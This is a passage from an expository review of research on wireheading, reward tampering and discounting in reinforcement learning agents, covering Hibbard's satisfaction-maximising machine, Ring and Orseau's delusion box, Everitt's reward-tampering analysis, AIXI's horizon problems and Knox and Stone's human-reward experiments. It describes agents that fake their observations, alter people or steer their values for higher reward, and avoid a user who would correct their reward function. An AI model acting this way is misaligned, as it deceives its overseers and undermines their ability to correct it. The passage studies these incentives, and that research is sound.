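Daniel Dewey generalised the argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey's reward maximiser acts to bring about futures in which it receives as much reward as possible. Its designers intend the reward to stand for some achievement, but the agent will change its surroundings to get the reward without the achievement whenever doing so yields more reward. Hibbard's machine fits this description closely, because people are part of its surroundings and their expressions of satisfaction are its reward.

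Dewey proposed agents with a different kind of goal. One of them, the value learner, is uncertain which utility function, or rule for scoring possible histories, is right. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, this agent scores each possible future by the mixture of utility functions it would hold in that future. This can give it a new incentive to steer what it learns. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a person wants quiet, which it can provide perfectly for a score of 1, or adventure, which it can provide only for a score of 0.6. Asking an honest question gives an expected score of 0.8. Asking a leading question that always produces the answer "quiet" gives a score of 1, provided the agent's learning rule treats the answer as true. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents have this incentive and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids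 it. Hibbard's plan to keep relearning what satisfaction looks like is open to the same kind of steering.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a more direct shortcut, the delusion box, which it defines as any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs from the environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, something to do in the world and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

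For a reinforcement learner, the reward arrives as part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau calculate when it will do so. Let p be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box and does not use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1−p), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

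p > 1/(2−r)

A confidence of about 83 per cent is enough if honest work earns 0.8 per step, and about 67 per cent is enough if it earns 0.5. The formula doesn't include the agent's horizon. Ring and Orseau's agent counts the next m steps equally and ignores later ones, but they note that the argument also holds for more general ways of weighting the future.

Ring and Orseau compared the reinforcement learner with three other agents. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to fake those observations, and an agent that seeks correct predictions uses it to make its inputs predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing new about the world from faked observations. They liken the reinforcement learner to a human drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information, because it has to falsify only its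 reward.

Ring and Orseau assume idealised agents that have already explored enough to believe in the box, and they present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. Their argument shows that foresight does not protect a system that has found such a shortcut, and that the incentive can extend well beyond the sensor. It leaves open whether a given trained system will find one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews arguments that such agents would seek power over people to control the reward.

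Researchers call both the rat's behaviour and the agent's "wireheading", which means directly producing the reward signal, or the pleasure it stands for, instead of the good the signal was meant to track. Hibbard's machine could do this by switching on people's pleasure centres, or by feeding its own cameras pictures of contented people and neglecting the real ones. Powell's objection concerned the first possibility, and Hibbard's answer about how people recognise a satisfied life would not prevent the second.

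### Hibbard's withdrawal

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard admitted that his machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He called this a specific case of the problem Hutter and Dewey had identified. The admission covered the 2001 column, the 2004 paper and a 2008 paper that had recast the idea as a social contract requiring any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

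In 2006 Hibbard asked Powell why a machine that understood people would do something to them that they clearly would not want. His admission in the 2012 note answers this, because the people who do the judging would want it once the machine had modified them. He did not concede that people with their pleasure centres switched on would count as satisfied, or that the machine would mistake smiley faces for people. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, though now moot.

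He did not connect the error with long-term weighting, although the example of altering people suggests that heavy weighting makes the error more likely. The design he proposed as a replacement also has a γ close to 1.

### Letting present people judge the future

The replacement rests on an idea that Hibbard (2012) had published in May of that year in the journal article *Model-Based Utility Functions*. A reinforcement learner takes its score from a signal. An agent with a model-based utility function first uses its whole history of actions and observations to estimate the state of the world, and then scores that estimate. If z is a possible state and h the history, the utility is

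u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u₀(h, z)

where P(z | h) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the state, u₀ is the score for that state, and the sum runs over all possible states.

Suppose a contented person scores 1 and a miserable one 0. If the camera is clear, a smile might raise the model's probability of contentment to 0.9, for a utility of 0.9. If the agent tapes a picture of a smile over the lens, the camera shows a smile whatever happens. But the taping is part of the agent's history, so the smile is no longer evidence of contentment, the probability stays at, say, 0.5, and the agent gains nothing from the deception. Hibbard argued that the agent also has a reason to keep observing, since better estimates of the state bring higher utility. That reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent that has learned the rules can work out the state without looking.

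In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compared this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. His model predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now, so he counts that future as bad. A far-sighted agent that valued nothing but pleasure could make the same decision only if it expected the addiction to go badly. Hibbard's reason also answers the euphoride case, because it would still hold if the drug worked perfectly and left him delighted with his new life.

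Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, turned this into a design for a machine that serves people. The design has two stages because learning what people value takes a powerful system, but such a system is safe only if it already knows those values. While many separate human-level agents talk to people and act in the world, the first-stage system only observes and builds a model that includes every person and their values. The second-stage system then uses the model to choose its actions.

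The second system could score a possible future by asking the simulated people living in it to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. Hibbard saw that this would bring back the old error, because the system could raise the ratings by changing the people. He therefore has simulated versions of today's people explore the future world through an interactive visualisation and rate what they find. The system draws these raters from a fixed list of people alive at the start, so that it gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

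Suppose people would rate their lives at 0.8 if left alone and at 1 if altered, but today's people, shown those altered lives, would rate them at 0.3. Under the first method, altering people gains 0.2 per step. Under the second, it loses 0.5 per step, and a high γ makes the total loss larger. Hibbard wanted γ close to 1 so that the system would take account of how people judge the long-term consequences of its actions. When present people are the judges, a high γ serves that aim by discouraging the system from altering people.

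Whether the system chooses permanent stimulation now depends on how people judge it from the outside. Hibbard considers it a weakness that the simulated people visualise the future rather than experience it. For this objection it is probably a strength, since someone who experienced the stimulation might approve of it. He also claims that the system will do nothing that a large majority would abhor. This is too strong, because the system averages people's ratings of each option and compares the averages, so very high ratings from some people can outweigh low ratings from the rest. He gives extra weight to low ratings, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

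He also acknowledges that he has not proved the system avoids all unintended behaviour, and that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function. The design also needs an accurate model. Hibbard remarked in 2013 that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

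The hardest question is what the system should do when people's values change on their own. If it keeps using today's values, it will eventually serve people by their great-grandparents' standards. Hibbard therefore thought that the system should update the values periodically, perhaps at every step, but he acknowledged risks in letting them evolve. A system that always chooses by people's current values has no direct reason to change people so that they give higher ratings later. But a series of small changes, each acceptable to the people who judge it, could still lead to a life that the first judges would have rejected. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) later called it "an interesting question" how current humans would value futures in which their values are changed, though the design assumes that they would mostly object.

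### What later work on reward tampering adds

Everitt and colleagues distinguished between tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, and tampering with its inputs. An agent that tapes a picture over its camera is tampering with the inputs. Changing what people count as a satisfied life is closer to tampering with the function, because in Hibbard's old design people's judgement is the rule.

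Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. The agent can visit a user who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change the reward function directly. A standard reinforcement learner changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges every future by its current reward function has no reason to step on the tiles. But if it also foresees that a correction would change its later choices, it avoids the user so that it will keep pursuing rocks. They show that an agent that ignores this effect when it plans neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles.

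Hibbard's updated design faces the same choice, which he left open. If the system foresees that its standards will follow people's values, it has a reason to stop those values from changing, even through ordinary experience or argument. If it ignores the coming updates, that reason disappears. But the guarantee also requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Human values are not private, because they also govern what people do. A machine might therefore still change people's values to make them more cooperative or harder-working, if today's judges liked the resulting world.

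Everitt and colleagues call Hibbard's remedy for input tampering "belief-based rewards", and note that he had demonstrated it only in specific cases. They add that the reward function must interpret the agent's internal beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by entering beliefs that the function misreads. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. Training a model to predict what its cameras will show does not push it to represent a person's satisfaction unless that satisfaction eventually affects something the cameras can detect.

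They also discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and others that could improve on freezing people's values at the start. The agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy designed to have very little influence on the user, and then pursues that. Hibbard's machine would then be guided by what people would have come to value if it had left them alone. It would follow them if they changed their minds, but would gain nothing by changing their minds itself. But the machine has to predict a history that never happens, and the longer it has been running, the further that history is from anything it can observe.

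These results concern what an agent has an incentive to do under stated assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms and experiments to later work. They also do not count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with it. If the designers define happiness as pleasure, so that stimulation correctly earns a reward of 1 and a good life earns 0.8, a machine that switches on everyone's pleasure centres has not tampered with its reward, and none of these remedies would stop it.

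## An idealised agent that must choose how far ahead to look

The simplest way to give the long term the heavy weight Hibbard wanted is to set γ to 1 and count all future rewards equally. AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward maximiser, is a good test of that choice. It draws the best possible conclusions from what it has observed, so if it behaves badly, poor reasoning isn't the cause.

### The free choice in AIXI

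AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI discards each program as soon as it contradicts those observations. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To compare actions, AIXI adds up expected rewards only up to some final step m.

Hutter calls the horizon, m, the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He was unsure whether this choice hardly matters once m is very large, or would prove to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

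Removing the limit altogether does not work. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. A working day earns 0 and a holiday earns 1. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, and an agent with no last day can always improve its plan by working longer. It never takes a holiday, and earns nothing. ("Lazy" is an odd word for an agent that never stops working.)

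### A reward that is always better tomorrow

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simpler example. An agent can collect a single reward at any step t. The reward is worth 1 − 1/t, which is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so the agent waits forever.

Discounting ends the wait. One more step multiplies the reward by t²/(t²−1), while the discount multiplies it by γ. Waiting therefore pays only as long as γt²/(t²−1) is greater than 1, which is the same as

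t < 1/√(1−γ)

| γ | Step at which the agent collects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | never | 0 |

The agent stops well short of its effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, because the gain from waiting shrinks quickly. If Hibbard's machine acted once a day with a γ of 0.9999, it would delay this reward by only about three months.

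Other rewards would lead the agent to wait much longer. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule that an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates become equal. Suppose a single reward starts at 0.01 and grows by 0.1 per cent a day until it reaches a maximum of 1. At γ = 0.99, the discount rate is about 1 per cent a day, so the agent collects at once. At γ = 0.9999, the rate is about 0.01 per cent a day, so the agent waits nearly thirteen years. If the reward had no maximum, the agent would never collect it, even though γ is below 1.

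This is the opposite of the failure that worried Hibbard. A machine with a very long horizon might keep investing in people's future happiness and let them go without it in the meantime. Hibbard's machine has some protection against this, because it earns reward at every step and people's satisfaction presumably has a ceiling. But if it could build better medicine or better models of human life by neglecting people for a decade, weighting future reward heavily would favour the neglect.

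Impatient agents postpone things too, but they postpone losses. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an agent will put off a mounting loss forever if the loss always grows more slowly than the discount rate, and they compare this to runaway debt. If a harm to people grew by 1 per cent a day, a machine with a discount rate of 2 per cent would leave it for tomorrow every day, while one with γ = 0.9999 would deal with it immediately.

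### Lifetimes, averages and ageing agents

A designer could instead give the agent a fixed lifetime and count every reward within it equally. The agent then collects Hutter's postponed reward at its last step. Hutter considers this approach correct when the designer knows the lifetime, but notes that people usually don't, because how long they run a system depends on how well it performs.

An agent with a fixed lifetime also behaves worse near its end. It refuses to give the harmful pleasure (+1 at once, −0.1 at every later step) while more than ten later steps remain, but gives it once fewer than ten remain, because most of the harm then falls after its lifetime. If the designers planned to replace such a machine next week, it would have no reason to consider how its actions affect people next year.

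Another option is to rank plans by their average reward per step over an infinite future, but no finite stretch of time affects that average. A plan that earns 0 for a million steps and 0.8 from then on has the same average as a plan that earns 0.8 throughout. A machine that maximised the average could therefore make people miserable for centuries without lowering its average. The average may also never converge. Hutter gives the example of a reward that switches between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, each run twice as long as the one before, so that the running average swings between one third and two thirds forever.

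Hutter also proved that the long-run average and the discounted value of the distant future have the same limit whenever both converge. This holds for any sequence of rewards and any discount weights that never rise and have a finite sum. But the result applies to two scores for the same stream of rewards, and agents that maximise different scores may still choose different streams.

Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, counts short-term losses that do not affect the long-run average. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy always exists in a problem with finitely many states and actions. It never wastes a million steps, because the lost reward would lower its discounted total at any γ below 1. Refusing the harmful pleasure is Blackwell optimal, since refusal is better for every γ above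 10/11. But so is altering people so that they are content with less, which was better in the earlier example for every γ above 100/101. The postponement example has no Blackwell optimal policy, because the best step at which to collect the reward keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

In 2006, Hutter recommended letting the weights depend on the agent's age. Under quadratic discounting, a reward at step t has a weight of about 1/t², whatever the present step is. For an agent of age k, about half of the remaining weight falls within the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Hutter finds this natural because people of age k rarely plan for more than the next k years.

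In the harmful-pleasure example, with weights of 1/(t(t+1)), which are nearly the same as 1/t² and easier to add up, the later harm counts for exactly 0.1k to an agent of age k. The agent gives the pleasure during its first nine steps, is indifferent at the tenth, and refuses from then on. A lasting harm of 0.001 per step outweighs the pleasure once the agent is more than 1,000 steps old. With age-based weighting, the agent eventually refuses however small the lasting harm is, which no fixed γ can achieve. The same arithmetic leads the agent to start altering people after step 100. Designers would also need to keep it away from people while it was young.

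### Plans that an agent does not keep

An agent is time-consistent if its later self still prefers the plan that its earlier self made. Some ways of weighting the future lack this property. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent with a sliding horizon, which always counts the next few steps equally and ignores everything after them. Suppose it counts only the present step and the next one. At step 2 of the postponement example it can have 0.5 now or 0.67 at step 3, so it plans to collect at step 3. When step 3 comes it can have 0.67 now or 0.75 at step 4, so it changes its plan. It delays for ever and earns nothing, although at every step it plans to collect at the next. Many game-playing programs look ahead in this way, but Lattimore and Hutter think that this rarely causes them serious trouble, presumably because few games reward waiting in this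 way.

Their main theorem identifies all the weightings that are time-consistent. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

where αₖ is a positive constant that may differ from one k to another. In words, the older agent must use the younger agent's weights, all multiplied by the same number. Multiplying every weight by one number changes no choice. If the ratio between two weights did change, someone could offer the agent a pair of rewards, one early and one late, over which its younger and older selves would disagree.

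Geometric discounting with a fixed γ passes this test, as do a fixed lifetime and Hutter's age-based weights. But if the weight depends only on the delay between now and the reward, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent choice, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. An agent that raises its γ while acting fails the test. Some researchers raise γ gradually during training, and an agent that continued to do so after release would be inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss is at most the sum of the changes in the weights over time, so small deviations such as rounding errors do little harm.

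The best-known inconsistent weighting is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away has the weight 1/(1+κd). A larger κ means steeper discounting. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 experiment by Leonard Green and colleagues, in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 per day reproduce this:

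| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | either |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

The person plans to wait for the larger sum but switches to the smaller one when it is less than nine days away. Under geometric discounting, the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ, so the delay doesn't affect the choice.

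A machine with such weights would plan to refuse a harmful pleasure and then provide it. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 when given, causes 0.1 of harm per step for the next 30 steps, and κ is 1. From 30 steps away, the machine values the pleasure at 0.03 and the harm at 0.07, so it plans to refuse. When it has to act, it values the pleasure at 1 and the harm at 0.30, so it gives the pleasure. Someone who inspected its plans 30 steps earlier would have found nothing wrong with them.

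*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. A better planner would treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can take an outcome it now values at 8 or leave the decision to its next self. The next self could choose an outcome the agent now values at 9, but because its weights are different, it will choose one the agent now values at 5. The agent should therefore take the 8. They also prove that such games always have a stable set of choices, though there may be more than one. With the two-step horizon, the agent can settle on collecting the reward at odd steps or at even steps, and the theory does not determine which. They take this as another reason to use consistent weights.

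Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several weightings of future reward in a small simulation. The agent knew the rules of its environment, so only the weighting and the accuracy of its search could affect its choices. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000 that was six steps away. With geometric discounting, it never departed from its plans. At γ = 0.4 or below it took the small reward every time, for a total of 792 over 200 steps. At γ = 0.6 or above it always went for the large one and earned 33,000.

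With hyperbolic discounting, the agent procrastinated at κ = 1.8. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more before setting off for the large one, so it never set off. With age-based weights, it took small rewards for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the large ones. It earned 15,412 and kept to its plans throughout.

The settings don't fit the formulas well, although Lamont and colleagues present these results as agreeing with the theory. They report far-sighted behaviour when κ was above 1.8 and short-sighted behaviour below it, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Even at κ = 3, the steepest setting they tried, a reward of 1,000 six steps away should be worth about 53, more than ten undiscounted small rewards. Their age-based formula should also have made the agent pursue the large reward from the start. Something in the search or the code probably caused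 the short-sighted behaviour, so the experiment illustrates procrastination but is weak evidence about which weights produce it. Lattimore and Hutter's proofs do not depend on the experiment.

### Looking too far with a poor model

AIXI's beliefs are as good as its observations allow. A real agent often plans with a rough model estimated from limited data, and it may then do better by looking less far ahead, even if its designers care about the distant future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They hold the evaluation discount factor, or true γ, fixed and vary only the γ the agent uses for planning.

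Their explanation is that a higher planning γ lets more policies look best. At γ = 0, barring ties, only one policy can look best, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ rises, the choice depends more on those predictions. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and when γ is close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could each look best under some model. An agent with little data may then overfit by choosing a policy that suits the accidental errors in its model.

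Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the resulting loss. One part of the limit falls as the planning γ approaches the true γ. The other part, which comes from errors in the model, grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. Raising the planning γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies this part by at least 10,000, and cancelling the increase would take at least a hundred million times as much data. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

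They tested the idea on 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99. For each environment they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs, built a model from each, and planned with different values of γ. The best planning γ could be lower than 0.99 and tended to rise with the amount of data. In a similar test with known rewards, raising γ always improved the policy's score in the estimated model, but in the real environment it improved the score up to a point and then made it worse.

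Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, also found support for the idea that a shorter horizon can help, especially when the agent cannot observe the whole state of its environment. A machine dealing with people is normally in this situation, because their thoughts and plans are mostly hidden from it. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that uses a learned model of its surroundings, varying only the number of steps it simulated. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent below the original six-step setting, because prediction errors had accumulated.

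The distant future still matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues judged each planning γ by the long-run score it produced, which they could calculate because they had built the environments themselves. Nobody can do this for a machine meant to look after people for thirty years, so its designers would have to guess how far to trust its model. If they trusted it too much, the machine would act on false predictions about the distant future, and if they trusted it too little, it might give people the harmful pleasure.

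### Whether one number can represent what people want

Even with a perfect model, a single γ might not describe people's wishes about time. The cliff walker in Pitis has reasonable preferences that no fixed γ reproduces. One of his axioms, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank future plans the same way before and after it takes its next action. His more flexible weights satisfy this axiom without being geometric, because they depend on the agent's state and action rather than on how far away a reward is. Pitis also shows that a fixed γ can give the correct value for the best plan if the designer adjusts the rewards, but the values of inferior plans may then be wrong. This matters for any machine that cannot find the best plan and has to choose among imperfect ones.

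Some apparently inconsistent preferences may be sensible responses to risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) cites work by Peter Sozou and others, who interpret people's discounting as uncertainty about how likely they are to lose a reward while they wait. Suppose the risk of losing a promised reward is either 10 or 50 per cent per step, and both are equally likely. The reward has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the first step. If it survives ten steps, its chance of surviving the next is about 90 per cent, because a reward exposed to the higher risk would almost certainly have been lost by then. The implied discount rate therefore falls with the delay, as in hyperbolic discounting. But an agent that learns from the reward's survival doesn't reverse its plans, because its later weights are the earlier ones multiplied by a constant, as Lattimore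 and Hutter's theorem requires.

An agent's attitude to risk also affects how far ahead it should look. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes an agent that must choose one of six targets at increasing distances. One pays a certain 20, and each of the others pays one of two equally likely amounts. The paper combines three degrees of risk aversion with two discount functions, geometric with γ = 0.8 and hyperbolic with κ = 1, and each of the six combinations has a different best target. For an agent that considers only the average payoff, switching from geometric to hyperbolic discounting moves the best choice from the second-nearest target to the nearest. For the most risk-averse agent, the same switch moves it from the fourth target, which pays the certain 20, to the most distant one, which pays 30 or 40. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than geometric ones over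 short delays and more slowly over long ones, so switching to them can favour either a nearer or a more distant target, depending on the agent's risk aversion.

A designer who estimated γ from people's behaviour would therefore have trouble knowing what they had measured. Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to impatience, the risk of losing the reward, and changes in the standard by which people value it, such as inflation. They also show that slow growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as steep discounting. Someone who takes $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow may be impatient, or may doubt that the money will still be there. A machine that copied one discount factor from that choice would keep giving this person rewards early even after it had guaranteed tomorrow's money.

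## Agents trained by people pressing reward keys

In Hutter's examples, the agent's reward follows a fixed formula. Hibbard's machine would get its reward from people, whose reactions to what they see aren't always consistent. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied how different discount factors affect agents whose only reward comes from a person at a keyboard. In the first two of their six experiments, the far-sighted agents did worst.

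### A model of the trainer

In these experiments, a person watches an agent on a screen and presses one key to reward its latest behaviour (+1) or another to punish it (−1). Pressing a key rapidly sends a stronger signal. Knox calls this interactive shaping in the 2012 thesis *Learning from human-generated reward*. Its main advantage is that the trainer doesn't need to know how to program.

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a system for this that Knox and Stone had introduced in 2009. People react late, so TAMER first divides the credit for each key press among the agent's most recent actions. In the maze experiments, it credited whatever the agent was doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the press. TAMER then fits a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for any action in any state.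 The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores what might follow, so γ is 0.

This makes learning easy, because the agent only has to predict a person's immediate reaction. But the trainer has to supervise individual moves. The model can record that the trainer likes a left turn at a certain corner, but not that the trainer wants the agent to reach the water.

VI-TAMER uses the same model of the trainer but plans ahead with it, and can do so at any γ. VI stands for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the bootstrapping update described earlier to every state. Each update uses the model's predicted reward and assumes that the agent will take the best action. The agent knows the layout of the maze and recalculates every value about forty times per step, so it nearly always takes the best action for its γ. If it fails, the likely cause is therefore the return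 it maximises rather than poor planning.

Knox and Stone also collected the discount factors that other researchers had used with human reward, in some cases by writing to them. The values were 0.7, 0.75 (twice), 0.9 (twice) and 0.99, whereas researchers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Even the agent with γ = 0.99, which learned to control a prosthesis, was short-sighted because it acted every 5 milliseconds. Its effective horizon was half a second, and a reward one second ahead kept only about 13 per cent of its weight. Nobody had previously pointed out or explained this preference for short horizons.

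### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone's explanation, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), begins with the tendency of human trainers to give more reward than punishment even when the agent is doing badly. In a 2008 study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers rewarded more often than they punished during the first quarter of the session, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from two of their own earlier experiments. Forty-five had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the trainers had trained Tetris agents that played too badly to clear ten lines in a game.

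This habit causes trouble in an episodic task, where reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward. Suppose an agent wanders in a loop of five steps. The trainer rewards the three steps that head towards the goal, ignores one, and punishes one that heads away. The agent receives an average reward of 0.4 per step and can repeat the loop forever. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

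Suppose also that the goal is five steps away and that each step towards it earns 1. Treating the loop as a steady 0.4 per step, the two returns are

goal: 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

loop: 0.4/(1 − γ)

The loop has the higher discounted return when 0.4 is greater than 1 − γ⁵. This requires γ⁵ to be above 0.6, so γ must be above about 0.903.

| γ | Return from going to the goal | Return from the loop |
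|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4.52 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | infinite |

The trainer could try adding a bonus for arriving, so that arriving is worth more than continuing the loop. At γ = 0.99, the bonus would have to equal about 37 extra presses of the reward key at the right moment. At γ = 1, no finite bonus would be large enough.

### Agents that avoid the goal

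The first experiment used mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must drive back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already taught this task to TAMER agents. Knox and Stone used the 19 models of those trainers' rewards to train new agents with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps.

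At γ = 1, the agents trained on all 19 models got the worst possible score, never reaching the top in the last 500 attempts. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and all five were going round in circuits.

The weakness of this experiment is that the trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0. They might have pressed the keys differently if they had watched a far-sighted agent go round in circles.

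In the second experiment, people trained agents live, and each agent learned with the discount factor being tested. Knox and Stone recruited the trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach a robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each move lasted 0.8 seconds. The session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or after 300 steps, about four minutes.

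After Knox and Stone excluded faulty records and trainers who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained. All 10 trainers with γ = 0 got their agent to the water five times, compared with 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The success rate of the 7 trainers at γ = 0.99 was between the rates at 0.9 and 1. Knox and Stone show these rates as bars without numbers, so the counts here are the ones that reproduce their significance tests. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be chance, but the differences between γ = 0 and both γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 are statistically significant.

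The trainers' rewards also fit the explanation. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any agent that did. The ratio separating the two groups fell as γ rose, so more far-sighted agents failed at lower ratios. Some trainers noticed that reward wasn't working, and one whose agent had γ = 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". Most trainers whose agents had γ of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded.

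Knox and Stone searched the 42 finished reward models for loops with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of them, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. All 35 agents would avoid the water for ever if they maximised their return at γ = 1.

A trainer who only punishes can solve the problem, because the agent then does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. But this works only if every ending is good. If the maze also contains a pit that ends the episode and is nearer than the water, the agent will head for the pit.

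### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone's remedy was to make the task continuing. When the agent reaches the water, it goes back to the start, and later rewards still count towards its return. In the earlier example, an agent that keeps walking to the goal now earns 1 per step forever, for a return of 1/(1−γ). Looping still gives a return of 0.4/(1−γ), so walking to the goal has the higher return at every γ below 1.

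More generally, if a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward in a continuing task, the return of every policy rises by c/(1−γ) and their order does not change. In an episodic task, a policy that lasts n steps gains c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which grows with n, so the added reward favours policies that take longer. The remedy does not remove every bad loop. A far-sighted agent would still prefer a loop in which the trainer gave more reward per step than on the way to the water.

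The third experiment repeated the second with a continuing task and 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got their agent to the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, where both the route and the loop have infinite returns, 12 of 23 did. The success rates at γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 were similar to those at 0.9 and 0.99. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) describes this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward.

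Knox and Stone also tested what the successful agents had learned beyond the route itself, because if short-sighted and far-sighted agents learn the route about equally well, a designer might as well choose the simpler γ = 0. They first placed each agent in ten cells away from the best route, which it might never have visited. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Then they blocked the best route near the water. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or γ = 0.7.

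These results suggest that a far-sighted agent can learn where the trainer wants it to go, whereas a short-sighted one learns only which moves the trainer likes. A far-sighted agent might eventually find a better route than any its trainer knows. The evidence is limited, though, because more than half of the agents with γ = 0.99 failed the second test. Agents with different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could explain some of the difference between them in the first test.

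### When the agent updates mainly nearby states

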